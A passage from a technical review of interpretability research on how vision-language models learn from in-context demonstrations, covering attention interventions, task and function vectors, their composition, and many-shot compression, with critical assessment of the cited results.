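Flattening attention lowers three of the models' scores to between 45 and 52%, about what they would get if they could see the query but had to guess the rule. This supports the claim that models need focused attention to pictures to learn from them in context. Gemma-3-27B's score of zero doesn't support it, because losing the benefit of the demonstrations should have left the model at about 48%. The zero suggests that the intervention broke its output altogether. The other models may have suffered some general damage too. Flattening attention in runs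 without demonstrations would have shown how much, but Wang and Li don't report this control. They also attribute the effect to the middle layers without saying that they flattened only those.

Even at its best, this experiment shows only that focused attention to pictures is necessary. The claim about transfer depends on the other intervention, which starts by finding the layer where the labels attend most narrowly to their pictures:

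$$\ell^* = \arg\min_\ell \sum_i \sum_h H\left(a_i^{(\ell,h)}\right), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Here $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the attention of demonstration $i$'s label to its image tokens at layer $\ell$ and head $h$, scaled to sum to one. The entropy $H$ is zero when all the attention is on one token and highest when it is spread evenly. At layer $\ell^*$, the method marks every image token that receives more than 1.5 times the average attention. In later layers, it multiplies the last token's attention to the marked tokens by a factor λ, usually 2, and rescales the weights so that they again sum to one. (The main text of the paper gives a formula that adds attention instead, but the appendix explains that multiplying worked better and is what the experiments used.)

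The gains are tiny. Besides the puzzle, Wang and Li tested two other tasks with 290 queries each, which makes twelve results over the four models. Six of these improved by one question, and two didn't change. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's improvement of 1.1 points is about three questions, and the baseline's standard deviation over three seeds is 0.8 points. When they varied λ from 1 to 5, accuracy stayed between 67.9 and 69.0%, with 68.3% at λ = 1, which changes nothing. The best setting was still slightly below the 69.1% they report elsewhere for the unmodified model.

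If failed transfer caused most of the gap between text and images, and this method repaired it, accuracy should rise by much more than one point. Either the method barely improves transfer or transfer isn't the main problem. The method may be too weak, since doubling an attention weight of 0.001 gives only 0.002. Wang and Li reasonably call the method exploratory, but they also present it as evidence that failed transfer causes the errors, and such a small gain is poor evidence for that.

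With four image demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 63.6% in the comparison with text and 69.1% in the interventions, probably because the test sets differ. The comparison used 1,000 puzzles, while the interventions seem to have used a set of 290, with demonstrations chosen for their similarity to the query. Gemma-3-12B scores 72.93% in both, which is odd if the test sets differ. The scores without demonstrations come from the 1,000 puzzles, so comparing them with the flattened scores mixes two test sets, as does comparing the reinforced 70.2% with the 88.4% for text.

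### What task vectors suggest about transfer

Patching tests the transfer claim more directly, because it puts the task information exactly where the model forms its answer. If a model builds a good rule from its demonstrations but fails to carry it to the query, patching should work better than prompting. Luo and colleagues found that it did for text demonstrations followed by an image query, and failed transfer is a natural explanation.

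The pattern is different for image demonstrations, the case Wang and Li set out to explain. In Idefics2, patching a vector made from images was less accurate than leaving the same kind of images in the prompt. Vectors made from images also did worse than vectors made from text when Luo and colleagues patched both into image queries. Patching transfers both kinds of vector in the same way, so the image vectors must contain less usable task information. Construction therefore seems to be a weak step for these tasks too.

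The two sets of results may not conflict, since the models differ and matching a flag to a country is harder than seeing that a circle is gray. Wang and Li could have settled the matter for the odd-one-out puzzle by making one vector from the text version and another from the image version, then patching each into image queries. If both vectors raised accuracy to the level of the text puzzles, the problem would be transfer. If only the text vector did, the problem would be construction.

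### Different components for words and pictures

Nikankin and colleagues found a different timing problem in single questions without demonstrations. They tested Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks: counting, arithmetic, naming the color of an object by its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging sentiment. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of heads and neurons, called a circuit, that preserved more than 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They replaced the activations of all other components with those from a run with a different answer.

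Text circuits contained 7% of the components on average, and image circuits contained 15%. After correcting for chance, the overlap between the two was almost zero at the tokens of the text or image itself, 12% at the question's tokens, and 38% at the last token.

Separate circuits can still produce a shared task vector, because two sets of components can write the same information into the residual stream in the same format. The question and answer circuits are interchangeable between text and images, which fits a shared representation. This is weaker evidence than Luo and colleagues' transfer experiments, because the question was written text in both versions and the model never had to infer the task from pictures.

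Image tokens align with text late, which could help explain why image demonstrations make poorer vectors. But copying late image activations back into earlier layers helped some tasks much more than others. Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, while gains on factual recall, the task closest to naming a capital from a flag, were only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The researchers kept the best-performing pair of layers, which makes some gain more likely. However, the same procedure gave smaller gains on text prompts than on image prompts in about 79% of cases.

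If the model can use a demonstration's picture only late in processing, the picture's label and the tokens after it may lack some of the information in it. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no trouble with the odd-one-out pictures when given no demonstrations, so late recognition can't fully explain that puzzle.

### Learning the format without the task

Demonstrations also show how long an answer should be and what kind of words it should contain. A model can learn this from the text and ignore the pictures. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, tested for this by taking the demonstrations from a different dataset than the query. They used TextVQA, whose questions are about writing in pictures, and OK-VQA, whose questions are about general knowledge. OpenFlamingo improved steadily with more demonstrations from the query's own dataset, but rarely with more from the other one.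 Scoring required an exact match, so the model lost points for correct answers in the wrong format, such as two words where the dataset's answer had one.

They then tried newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash. For the models trained to reason, they added step-by-step reasoning to the demonstrations to give the models more to learn from. They report that demonstrations usually didn't help, but their results depend strongly on the dataset. On TextVQA and OK-VQA, which are scored by matching words, the best result with demonstrations beat the result without them in 16 of 24 comparisons. On three reasoning datasets, where another language model judged the answers, this happened in only 15 of 42. With demonstrations, Llama-3.2-11B's score rose from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA but stayed at 84.0% on one of the reasoning datasets. One would expect this if demonstrations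 mostly teach format, although the datasets differ in more than their scoring.

Demonstrations could even lower a model's score. On M3CoT, one of the reasoning datasets, the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT scored 56.3% without demonstrations and 42.3% with eight that gave only the answer. Adding reasoning to the demonstrations, to match the format of the model's own answers, raised the score to 51.0%. Correcting that reasoning made no consistent difference.

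Replacing the demonstration images is a more direct test. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025), dos Santos, Colombini and Avila tested seven models on image captioning. When they replaced the demonstration images with black ones and kept the captions, most models scored about the same. When they removed the images, the base version of Idefics2 got much worse. They suggest that this model depends on the alternation of images and text that it saw in training, so a drop after removing images doesn't prove that the model was using their content. Their setup also made the captions unusually helpful, because they chose demonstrations whose images resembled the query image, so the captions often described something similar.

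Captioning and ordinary visual questions are a poor test of whether models infer tasks from pictures, because the prompt already states the task. Huang and colleagues themselves distinguish such tasks from those that require inferring a rule. When there is no rule to infer, ignoring the demonstration pictures may be sensible, so these findings don't conflict with the idea of a shared task vector.

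It is unclear how much of an image-based task vector comes from the images. In Luo and colleagues' tasks, text and image demonstrations have the same written answers. A list such as Athens, Rome and Paris strongly suggests capitals, even without the flags. The two kinds of vector may be similar partly because both reflect these answers. Making a vector from demonstrations with blacked-out images would show how much the images add, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a test.

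A model could also use demonstrations without forming a task vector. In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial classification tasks. These models learned to find a matching example in the prompt and copy its label. This works when the query resembles a demonstration, but copying a label can't produce the capital of a country that isn't in the demonstrations.

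### Tasks that need the demonstration pictures

*True Multimodal In-Context Learning Needs Attention to the Visual Context* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces TrueMICL, a benchmark of seven tasks designed to be unsolvable without the demonstration images. In one task, each picture shows a clock, and the answer is the product of the two numbers its hands point at. In another, pictures show arithmetic problems such as "2 ? 9", and the model must infer from the demonstrations whether the question mark means plus, minus or times.

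| Average accuracy on TrueMICL (%) | No demonstrations | Four demonstrations, images removed | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 36.4 | 41.0 | 77.7 |
| Idefics3 | 26.0 | 29.1 | 42.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 23.0 | 27.9 | 44.6 |

On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, Qwen2-VL scored 78.6, 78.7 and 79.1% under the same three conditions. So demonstration images help the model much only when the task depends on them. Removing the images makes the prompt unusual, but this did no harm on VQAv2, so the unusual prompt probably explains little of the 37-point difference on TrueMICL.

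The average doesn't show how much the tasks differ. The pictures raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 18.7 to 67.3% on the unknown-operator task but only from 27.7 to 31.0% on the clock task. Some tasks also don't meet the benchmark's own standard. The model solved 88% of the sudoku puzzles with no demonstrations, and in the benchmark's odd-one-out task, which Wang and Li adapted, the written answers already reveal whether the rule concerns color or shape. Qwen2-VL scored 86.7% on that task with four demonstrations, well above the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Wang and Li's version. The size of the failure evidently depends heavily on the exact pictures and prompts.

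Chen and colleagues also tried to make models attend more to pictures. In the first layer, their method multiplies each attention head's scores for each image by a separate learned factor. With five images and 32 heads, this takes only 160 factors, which they trained on 30 labeled examples per task. In Qwen2-VL, the share of attention going to images rose from 28% to 46.7%, and average accuracy on TrueMICL rose from 77.7% to 83.0%. The other two models gained 7 and 8 points.

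This is better evidence than Wang and Li's that too little attention to pictures limits in-context learning, because the gains are several times larger. Training on labeled examples of the task could account for some of the gains, but factors trained on one task also improved most of the others, usually by 1 to 4 points. The result is also consistent with the poor performance of image-based task vectors. If a model attends too little to the pictures while it forms the vector, the patched vector will lack information from them.

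### Larger models and misleading pictures

Much of the evidence that models merely imitate demonstrations comes from small or older models. Wang, Wu and colleagues found in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) that demonstrations help larger models more. They used edited pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect, such as a peacock with three legs, which models often say has two. The demonstrations were pictures of other animals, some ordinary and some edited, labeled with the correct number of legs. Four other tasks covered the colors of animals, the shapes of traffic signs, and the directions and positions of objects.

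With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-235B improved by 27.2 points on edited pictures and by 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on edited pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. This gap suggests that the demonstrations taught these models more than the format, which should have helped about equally with both kinds of picture. The versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less, and the gap was less clear. Shuffling the labels in the demonstrations hardly affected small models, which also suggests that they were learning the format.

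Larger models may improve partly because they learn to avoid the usual answer. On ordinary pictures, leg-counting accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points in the two larger models. The models could learn this from labels such as "three" and "five" without the pictures.

Attention changed in the expected direction, however. After 16 demonstrations, the answer attended less to image tokens that decode to "peacock" and more to those that decode to "leg". The "peacock" tokens were causing some of the errors, because blocking them in prompts without demonstrations raised Gemma-4-31B's leg-counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%, and this helped more than blocking the same number of random image tokens.

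The question in the prompt already specified the task, so the demonstrations mainly made these models use the picture instead of prior knowledge about the animal. They didn't reliably help the models count 8 to 16 simple shapes, which is difficult even though no prior knowledge interferes. For some numbers, such as 10 and 15, accuracy was lower than without demonstrations. The researchers conclude that demonstrations select an ability the model already has, and Khatri and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about models that produce images. Patching in a task vector made from such demonstrations probably wouldn't teach the model to count either.

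## Attention heads that carry visual relations, and adding task vectors together

Learning from demonstrations is especially hard when the rule is a relation between objects in a picture. Fu and colleagues studied this in two vision-language models, OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B. They looked for the attention heads that carry relations such as "above" or "holding", built function vectors from them, and tried combining the vectors to express relations they had no vector for.

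Each demonstration consists of a picture, the name of one object in it, and the name of a second object as the answer. In a prompt for "above", the second object is always above the first, but the prompt never contains the word "above". The model then gets a new picture and the name of an object in it, and has to name the object above that object.

Each synthetic picture has one object near the center, four others above, below, left and right of it, and a sixth farther away. Fu and colleagues checked beforehand that both models could name the objects. They also used photographs from GQA, a dataset with labeled relations, for seven spatial relations and five actions (carrying, holding, riding, sitting on and wearing).

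| Accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | One | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, synthetic pictures | 4.8 | 8.7 | 9.7 |
| OpenFlamingo, spatial relations in photographs | 11.8 | 16.8 | 19.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, actions in photographs | 21.8 | 36.2 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, synthetic pictures | 19.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, spatial relations in photographs | 21.6 | 27.4 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, actions in photographs | 39.9 | 46.8 | 57.7 |

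In a synthetic picture, naming one of the other five objects at random would be right 20% of the time. Qwen3-VL starts at that level and gains only 7 points from four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scores well below 20%, so its answer must often be something other than these five objects.

### Scoring one head at a time

To find the relevant heads, Fu and colleagues used the average indirect effect, which Todd and colleagues introduced for text. They averaged each head's output over many prompts whose demonstrations all show the same relation. Instead of shuffling the answers, as Todd and colleagues did, they used mixed prompts whose four demonstrations show above, below, left and right once each. These prompts keep the same format and real object names but have no consistent relation.

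A head's score, called its average indirect effect, is the average rise in the probability of the right answer when its mean output over consistent prompts is patched into mixed-up prompts. Suppose a head outputs just two numbers, and its outputs on three consistent prompts for "above" are (0.8, 0.4), (1.0, 0.2) and (1.2, 0.0). The mean is (1.0, 0.2). On a mixed-up prompt, the head outputs (0.3, 0.9) and the model gives the right object a probability of 0.10. Replacing that output with (1.0, 0.2) raises the probability to 0.16, an effect of 0.06. If the effects on two other mixed-up prompts are 0.02 and −0.01, the head's score is (0.06 + 0.02 − 0.01) ÷ 3, or about 0.023.

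The mixed-up prompts keep the format, so a head that carries only the format should score close to zero. This makes the measure fairly specific to the relation. As in MAE-VQGAN, though, the measure can miss heads that work only in combination.

Only a few heads scored high, mostly in the middle layers. Like Todd and colleagues, Fu and colleagues summed the mean outputs of the top ten heads to get a function vector $v_t$ for each relation $t$, and injected it at the last token of a prompt with no demonstrations.

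An answer counts as correct if the model's most probable next token is the first token of the right object's name.

### How many heads and demonstrations

On the synthetic pictures, injection worked best at around layer 19 and less well much earlier or later, as with most task vectors. For photographs, Fu and colleagues used layer 8 when they trained their vectors, so the best layer probably depends on the images too.

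Accuracy rose quickly with the number of heads included, peaked at roughly 6 to 12, and then declined as the number increased to 50. The paper attributes the decline to noise from heads that have little to do with the relation. Another possible cause is that the vector is a sum, so it tends to get longer as heads are added, and the method has no strength setting to compensate. Searching over strengths for each number of heads would separate the two explanations.

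Making the vector from prompts with four demonstrations instead of two barely changed performance, and using eight sometimes made it slightly worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models may struggle with longer prompts. Another possible explanation comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors from individual demonstrations. If each demonstration contributes its own estimate of the task, adding more mainly reduces noise, which averaging over many prompts already does.

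### The extracted vector and the trained vector

Fu and colleagues tested two versions of each vector. The extracted vector is the sum of the ten heads' mean outputs. The trained vector starts as the extracted one, and gradient descent then adjusts it while the model's weights stay fixed. For the synthetic pictures, they trained it for ten epochs on 1,000 labeled examples without demonstrations. This training directly increased the probability of the right answer, whereas some other methods train a vector to imitate the effect of demonstrations.

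The most demanding test used ten objects that appeared in none of the pictures for extraction or training:

| Accuracy on unseen objects (%) | OpenFlamingo | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Extracted vector | 11.0 | 23.3 |
| Trained vector | 13.6 | 72.2 |

In Qwen3-VL, the extracted vector scores 2 points higher than the demonstrations and only 3 points above random guessing. Training on a thousand labeled examples adds another 49 points, bringing the score to 72.2%. That score is weak evidence of what the model learns from demonstrations, because nearly all of the improvement came from the labeled examples.

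The same trained vector is inserted in every run for a given relation, so it can't contain the answers. It is inserted only at the last token, so it can't change how the model processes the picture or the object name, which come earlier. Those earlier tokens must therefore already contain information about where the objects are, and the vector causes the model to use it at the last token. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites experiments on the same model, Qwen3-VL-4B, that patched activations between pictures and their mirror images. They indicate that the model gets spatial relations from the text tokens of the query rather than directly from the image tokens.

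Injecting the extracted vector at the last token adds only 2 points, so failed transfer to the query is unlikely to be the main reason the demonstrations fail. The model probably never forms a good representation of the relation from these demonstrations, or forms one that the ten heads don't capture.

Fu and colleagues don't report training from a random starting vector, so it's unclear whether extraction contributed anything to the 72.2%. They also don't report asking the model directly which object is above the camera. If Qwen3-VL answers that question well, the trained vector may have the same effect as the word "above".

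OpenFlamingo's four spatial vectors have pairwise cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.96, even for opposites such as above and below (0.94). They may mostly encode that the answer should be another object in the picture, rather than a specific relation. That alone could improve OpenFlamingo's accuracy, since without demonstrations it scores far below random guessing. Selecting heads by their effect on mixed-up prompts doesn't remove this information, because the vector contains everything in those heads' mean outputs, including any information about the format.

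The same doubt applies to a transfer test that Fu and colleagues ran only on OpenFlamingo. Vectors extracted from synthetic pictures worked about as well on photographs as vectors extracted from photographs. Fu and colleagues conclude that the vectors are general representations of relations, but vectors that encoded only the format would transfer just as well. Injecting the "below" vector when the right answer is the object above would distinguish the two explanations, but they don't report that test. Qwen3-VL's vectors differ much more from one another. Those for "above" and "below" have a similarity of 0.01, though those for "above" and "right", which should be unrelated, have a similarity of 0.56.

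### Heads for other visual tasks

It would be useful to know whether the heads that carry relations also carry other tasks. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) compared heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B across four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, writing a caption, and picking the right caption from a list. All four tasks used the same 12,000 photographs, so differences between tasks can't come from the images.

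They replaced one head's output in a normal run with the average output of the other heads in its layer, then measured how much the task score dropped. Fu and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, by repairing a mixed-up prompt. The drop identifies heads that the model needs, whereas the average indirect effect identifies heads that are sufficient to move the model toward a task. A head can score high for any kind of work the model needs. For example, the prompt states the task in words and contains no demonstrations, so a head that helps recognize letters can score high for reading text without carrying information about which task to perform.

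Important heads were rare in both models. Disabling the top-ranked heads lowered performance quickly at first, but the decline leveled off after 26 to 30 heads in LLaVA-1.5 and 23 to 25 in Qwen2.5-VL, depending on the task. That is about 3% of all heads, though more than the ten in Fu and colleagues' vectors.

For all four tasks, important heads were most common in the middle layers. Picking a caption depended more on early and middle layers, while reading text and writing captions depended more on middle and late ones. The important heads for question answering were more spread out across layers. This comparison is based on heat maps, and the paper does not report how many individual heads the tasks share.

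It does measure sharing for neurons in the feed-forward networks. The researchers disrupted the important heads and ranked neurons by how much their contribution to the right answer fell. Masking the top 1% lowered task scores by an average of 18% in LLaVA-1.5 and 22% in Qwen2.5-VL. When they disrupted random heads to produce the ranking, the drops were only 7% and 12%. Neurons shared by several tasks usually had more influence than those specific to one task, especially if question answering was among the tasks.

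Studies of narrower tasks found less overlap between the heads that different tasks use. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used patching to compare locating an object with classifying it. A handful of heads accounted for nearly the whole effect, and the two tasks depended on different heads. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) compared locating objects with judging the spatial relation between them, which is closer to Fu and colleagues' work. The strongest heads for these two tasks were also largely different. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the heads for relations were concentrated around layers 16 to 20, while those for locating objects had weaker effects and were more scattered. *Attention in Space* (2026) reports that vision-language models have fewer heads for spatial reasoning than for other functions.

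These findings are compatible if tasks use different heads within the same general region of the network. None of the studies tests whether the heads that perform a task also convey it from the demonstrations to the query. Computing both scores for the same heads in one model would show whether they do.

### Weighted sums that solve analogies

If a model has one vector for "above" and another for "left of", mixing the two might express "above and to the left". Fu and colleagues tested this with analogies. The model gets one example of an unknown diagonal relation in a source picture and must apply it in a target picture. The method uses no vector for the diagonal relation.

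Let $x_1$ and $y_1$ be the two objects in the source example. The method injects each of the four basic vectors in turn and records the probability that the model gives to $y_1$. These probabilities, scaled to sum to one, are the weights of the mixture:

$$w_t = \frac{P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_t)}{\sum_{t'} P(y_1 \mid x_1, v_{t'})}, \qquad v_{\text{composite}} = \sum_t w_t v_t$$

Suppose the source picture shows a lamp above and to the left of a camera. Given the camera, the model names the lamp with a probability of 0.30 when it has the vector for "above", 0.24 with "left of", 0.04 with "right of" and 0.02 with "below". The sum is 0.60, so the weights are 0.50, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.03, and

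$$v_{\text{composite}} = 0.50\,v_{\text{above}} + 0.40\,v_{\text{left}} + 0.07\,v_{\text{right}} + 0.03\,v_{\text{below}}$$

The method injects this vector while the model processes the target picture without the source example. On 1,000 such problems, Qwen3-VL reached 45.1% accuracy with the vector and 28.7% with four demonstrations in the prompt. OpenFlamingo reached 16.8% and 8.1%, respectively.

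The paper doesn't make clear whether the four basic vectors are the extracted or the trained ones. They are probably the trained ones, since Qwen3-VL's extracted vectors reached only 23.3% on their own relations with unseen objects. In that case, the comparison with demonstrations is uneven, because the mixture also benefits from the labeled examples used in training. If OpenFlamingo's vectors were the extracted ones, they would be so similar that changing the weights could have little effect.

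A model could also reach 45% without combining two relations. The pictures for the basic relations have one object in each of the four directions, and the analogy pictures probably have one in each of the four diagonal positions. If so, a model that understood only "above" could rule out the two lower objects and guess between the upper two. It would be right about half the time if it also ignored the distant sixth object. The paper doesn't compare the mixture with the best single vector, which would be necessary to show that the mixture combines two relations. It also doesn't test equal or fixed weights, though Fu and colleagues expect that a fixed half-and-half mixture might do even better.

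All the combined relations were diagonal directions. Fu and colleagues didn't combine actions with each other or with directions, so it's unknown whether the method works for a relation such as "holding something above".

### Adding the vectors of subtasks

Another kind of combination requires the model to satisfy more than one condition at once. Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026) tested this in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models* with questions about the attributes of objects. A subtask concerns one attribute, such as shape or color, and a combined task concerns two or three. For example, the model receives a picture with the word "cube" in a subtask and a picture with "red cube" in the combined task, and answers yes or no to each.

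They made task vectors as Hendel and colleagues did, from three demonstrations and a dummy query, but injected them instead of patching them. They then compared the vector from the combined task with the plain sum of the two subtask vectors, $v_1 + v_2$. The pictures came from GQA and from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with simple shapes. These are average accuracies over the attribute pairs that Shi and colleagues tested on all three models, five for CLEVR and three for GQA:

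| Model and pictures | Three demonstrations | Vector from the combined task | Sum of subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics-8B, CLEVR | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CLEVR | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, CLEVR | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Idefics-8B, GQA | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, GQA | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, GQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

In Idefics-8B, the sum of two subtask vectors works almost as well as the vector from the combined task. Over all ten CLEVR pairs that Shi and colleagues tried on this model, the sums averaged 0.67 and the combined-task vectors 0.69. Sums of randomly chosen subtask vectors averaged 0.39, so the choice of subtasks matters. Adding three vectors also worked for two sets of three attributes drawn from shape, color, size and material, with scores of 0.96 and 0.90. Results were weaker when position was one of the attributes.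 For shape, color and position, the sum scored 0.52 and the combined-task vector 0.77.

Adding task vectors failed on CLEVR in the other two models. Qwen2-VL gives the stronger evidence, because the vector from the combined task worked well (0.64) and the sum did not (0.21). Shi and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision-language models are additive, but their results support this consistently in only one of the three models.

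The good GQA results for LLaVA-1.5 are also hard to trust. Its summed vector for shape and color scored 0.24 when each vector in the sum came from two demonstrations and 0.69 when each came from three. On CLEVR, Qwen2-VL's score for the same combination fell from 0.50 with two demonstrations to 0.18 with three. The paper doesn't explain either change.

The yes-or-no format also makes the scores harder to interpret. If all the tasks use it and the two answers are equally common, a sum that conveyed only the format would score 0.50, the same as guessing. But then the random sums should also score about 0.50, and they score less. Reporting how often the model answered in the right format would help explain the scores.

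Two other comparisons seem to support adding task vectors. The summed vector and the vector from the combined task shared 7 of the 10 heads that mattered most after injection. The two vectors also point in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.83 in Idefics-8B on CLEVR. However, the similarities were higher (0.85 to 0.90) in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, where the sums failed. As with vectors from a text-only model, a high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee that one vector can replace another.

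### The part that all task vectors share

Task vectors from the same model have a lot in common, probably because they all encode the prompt's format. Suppose each vector is a common part $c$ plus a part specific to its task, so that $v_1 = c + s_1$ and $v_2 = c + s_2$. Adding them gives

$$v_1 + v_2 = 2c + s_1 + s_2$$

Adding two task vectors combines their specific parts as intended, but it also doubles the common part, which a vector made directly from the combined task would contain only once. This could be why Shi and colleagues' sums failed on CLEVR in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, where even random sums had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the vector from the combined task. The doubling can't be the whole explanation, because the similarities are nearly as high on GQA, where the sums seemed to work. Subtracting one copy of the common part would be an easy test.

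Hojel and colleagues did something like this in MAE-VQGAN. They wanted the model to segment an object in a picture with a missing square, which requires both filling in the gap and producing a mask. They combined their vectors as

$$v = v_{\text{inpaint}} + v_{\text{segment}} - v_{\text{identity}}$$

where the identity task is to copy the input. If copying has little specific content of its own, then $v_{\text{identity}} \approx c$ and the result is $c + s_{\text{inpaint}} + s_{\text{segment}}$, with one copy of the common part. Keeping the size right matters even more here, because these vectors replace activations instead of adding to them. The segmentation vector alone left holes in the masks, and the combination gave masks that looked more complete. Hojel and colleagues judged this only by eye on a few examples, so there is no measurement of how often it works.

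Fu and colleagues' mixtures also avoid doubling the common part, because their weights sum to one, but this weakens each specific part. In the lamp example, the vector contains only half of what is specific to "above" and 40% of what is specific to "left of".

Averaging can also combine two vectors for the same task. Luo and colleagues averaged a vector made from a written instruction with one made from text examples, then patched the result into image queries in Idefics2. With five examples, the average did 18% better than the example vector alone, and its results varied less between sets of examples. They suggest that the instruction defines the task without depending on which examples are in the prompt, while the examples show what an answer should look like. The average may also do better because averaging two imperfect estimates of the same thing usually reduces the error. They tested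 this only on Idefics2.

The evidence for addition within a single task is stronger, though it comes from text-only models. To get a vector for each demonstration, Wang and colleagues blocked the last token's attention to all the other demonstrations. They then looked for one set of weights, used for every prompt, that would combine these vectors into the full function vector. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the originals, and injecting them kept most of the originals' effect on accuracy. Some of this follows from how attention works, because a head's output is already a weighted sum over tokens.

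The same study found that when some demonstrations fit several rules and others fit only one, the model gives more attention to those that fit only one. This effect is stronger when the demonstrations can influence each other. Fixed sums are limited because vectors made in separate runs can't adjust to each other in this way, which may be one reason addition across tasks is less reliable.

Addition also ignores order. "The object above the one on the left" and "the object to the left of the one above" can be different objects, but $v_{\text{above}} + v_{\text{left}}$ is the same vector for both. Hojel and colleagues' combination comes closest to a sequence of steps, since the model has to fill in the gap and segment the object. But either order should give much the same mask, so this combination doesn't show whether a combined vector can represent steps whose order matters.

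## Compressing many demonstrations into attention-head activations

Qwen-VL, an open vision-language model from 2023, converts each image into 256 tokens and accepts up to 8,192 tokens. Its prompt can therefore hold at most 32 images, even without text. One must be the query, which leaves room for 31 demonstrations. Four hundred demonstrations would need 102,400 tokens for the images alone, more than twelve times the limit.

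Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, used a task vector to get around this limit. They gave the model the demonstrations a few at a time, averaged the activations, and patched the averages into later runs. They tested four models with the same context length but different numbers of tokens per image:

| Model | Tokens per image | Images that fit in 8,192 tokens |
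|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 256 | 32 |
| VILA-1.5-8B | 144 | 56 |
| Idefics2-8B | 64 | 128 |
| Mantis-LLaMA3-8B | 64 | 128 |

GPU memory can run out before the context window is full. Huang and colleagues could fit at most 25 demonstrations into a Qwen-VL prompt on a 48 GB GPU.

### From demonstrations to patched heads

The first step computes the values to patch in. For questions about images, the model runs $T = 100$ times. The prompt $I_t$ for run $t$ contains four randomly chosen demonstrations and a query. At the last token, the method records the output $z_i$ of every attention head $i$, before projection into the residual stream, and averages it over the runs:

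$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_i(I_t)$$

Each prompt contains only five images, or 1,280 image tokens in Qwen-VL, but the average draws on 400 demonstrations.

The second step chooses which heads to patch, using 100 further labeled examples. Each head has an on/off switch, and REINFORCE learns the probability that it is on, as in Hojel and colleagues' search on MAE-VQGAN. For each example, the method tries 32 settings of the switches and measures the loss on the first token of the correct answer. This takes 3,200 runs of the model, compared with 192,000 in the earlier search. A final random draw from the learned probabilities fixes the set of heads, so chance determines whether a head with a probability near one half is included.

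In the third step, the model gets a new query, and the averages replace the outputs of the chosen heads at its last token.

Values and locations come from different examples because the two steps use different prompts. The values come from prompts with four demonstrations, while the patched run usually has none. Patching a given head may help with one prompt format but hurt with another.

Suppose one head carries information about how to answer, another carries details of the query picture, and a third copies a label from a demonstration in the prompt. Patching the first should help. The search should not select the second, because patching it would replace details of the current picture with an average over 100 others. Whether to patch the third depends on the final prompt. Patching it loses nothing if the prompt has no demonstrations to copy from, but would erase the label if the model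 needs one from a demonstration. The search therefore needs examples in the final format to make this choice.

### Results on questions about images

The main tests used general-knowledge questions from OK-VQA and photographs from VizWiz that visually impaired people took and asked questions about. Huang and colleagues made the vectors from training examples and tested them on the validation sets, limiting answers to ten tokens.

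| Accuracy (%) | No demonstrations | Four | Eight | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, Qwen-VL | 35.2 | 42.0 | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| VizWiz, Idefics2 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| VizWiz, VILA-1.5 | 28.0 | 39.3 | 44.2 | 55.2 |
| VizWiz, Mantis | 36.3 | 26.4 | 27.5 | 51.0 |
| OK-VQA, Qwen-VL | 58.6 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| OK-VQA, Idefics2 | 52.4 | 51.5 | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| OK-VQA, VILA-1.5 | 32.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
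| OK-VQA, Mantis | 51.7 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 52.8 |

On VizWiz, the vector beats prompting with eight demonstrations in all four models, by margins from 1.3 points in Qwen-VL to 23.5 in Mantis. Mantis is unusual because it does worse with demonstrations in the prompt than with none. On OK-VQA, the vector only ties with prompting with four demonstrations in Qwen-VL. It beats the best prompt by less than a point in Idefics2 and Mantis, and by 4.1 points in VILA-1.5.

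Eight demonstrations are a low bar, though, because Qwen-VL's prompt has room for many more. In further tests on VizWiz, Huang and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations in the prompt, and also the number in each of the runs behind the vector:

| Demonstrations per prompt | Left in the prompt | Vector from 100 runs | Vector from 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42.0 | 45.2 | 48.3 |
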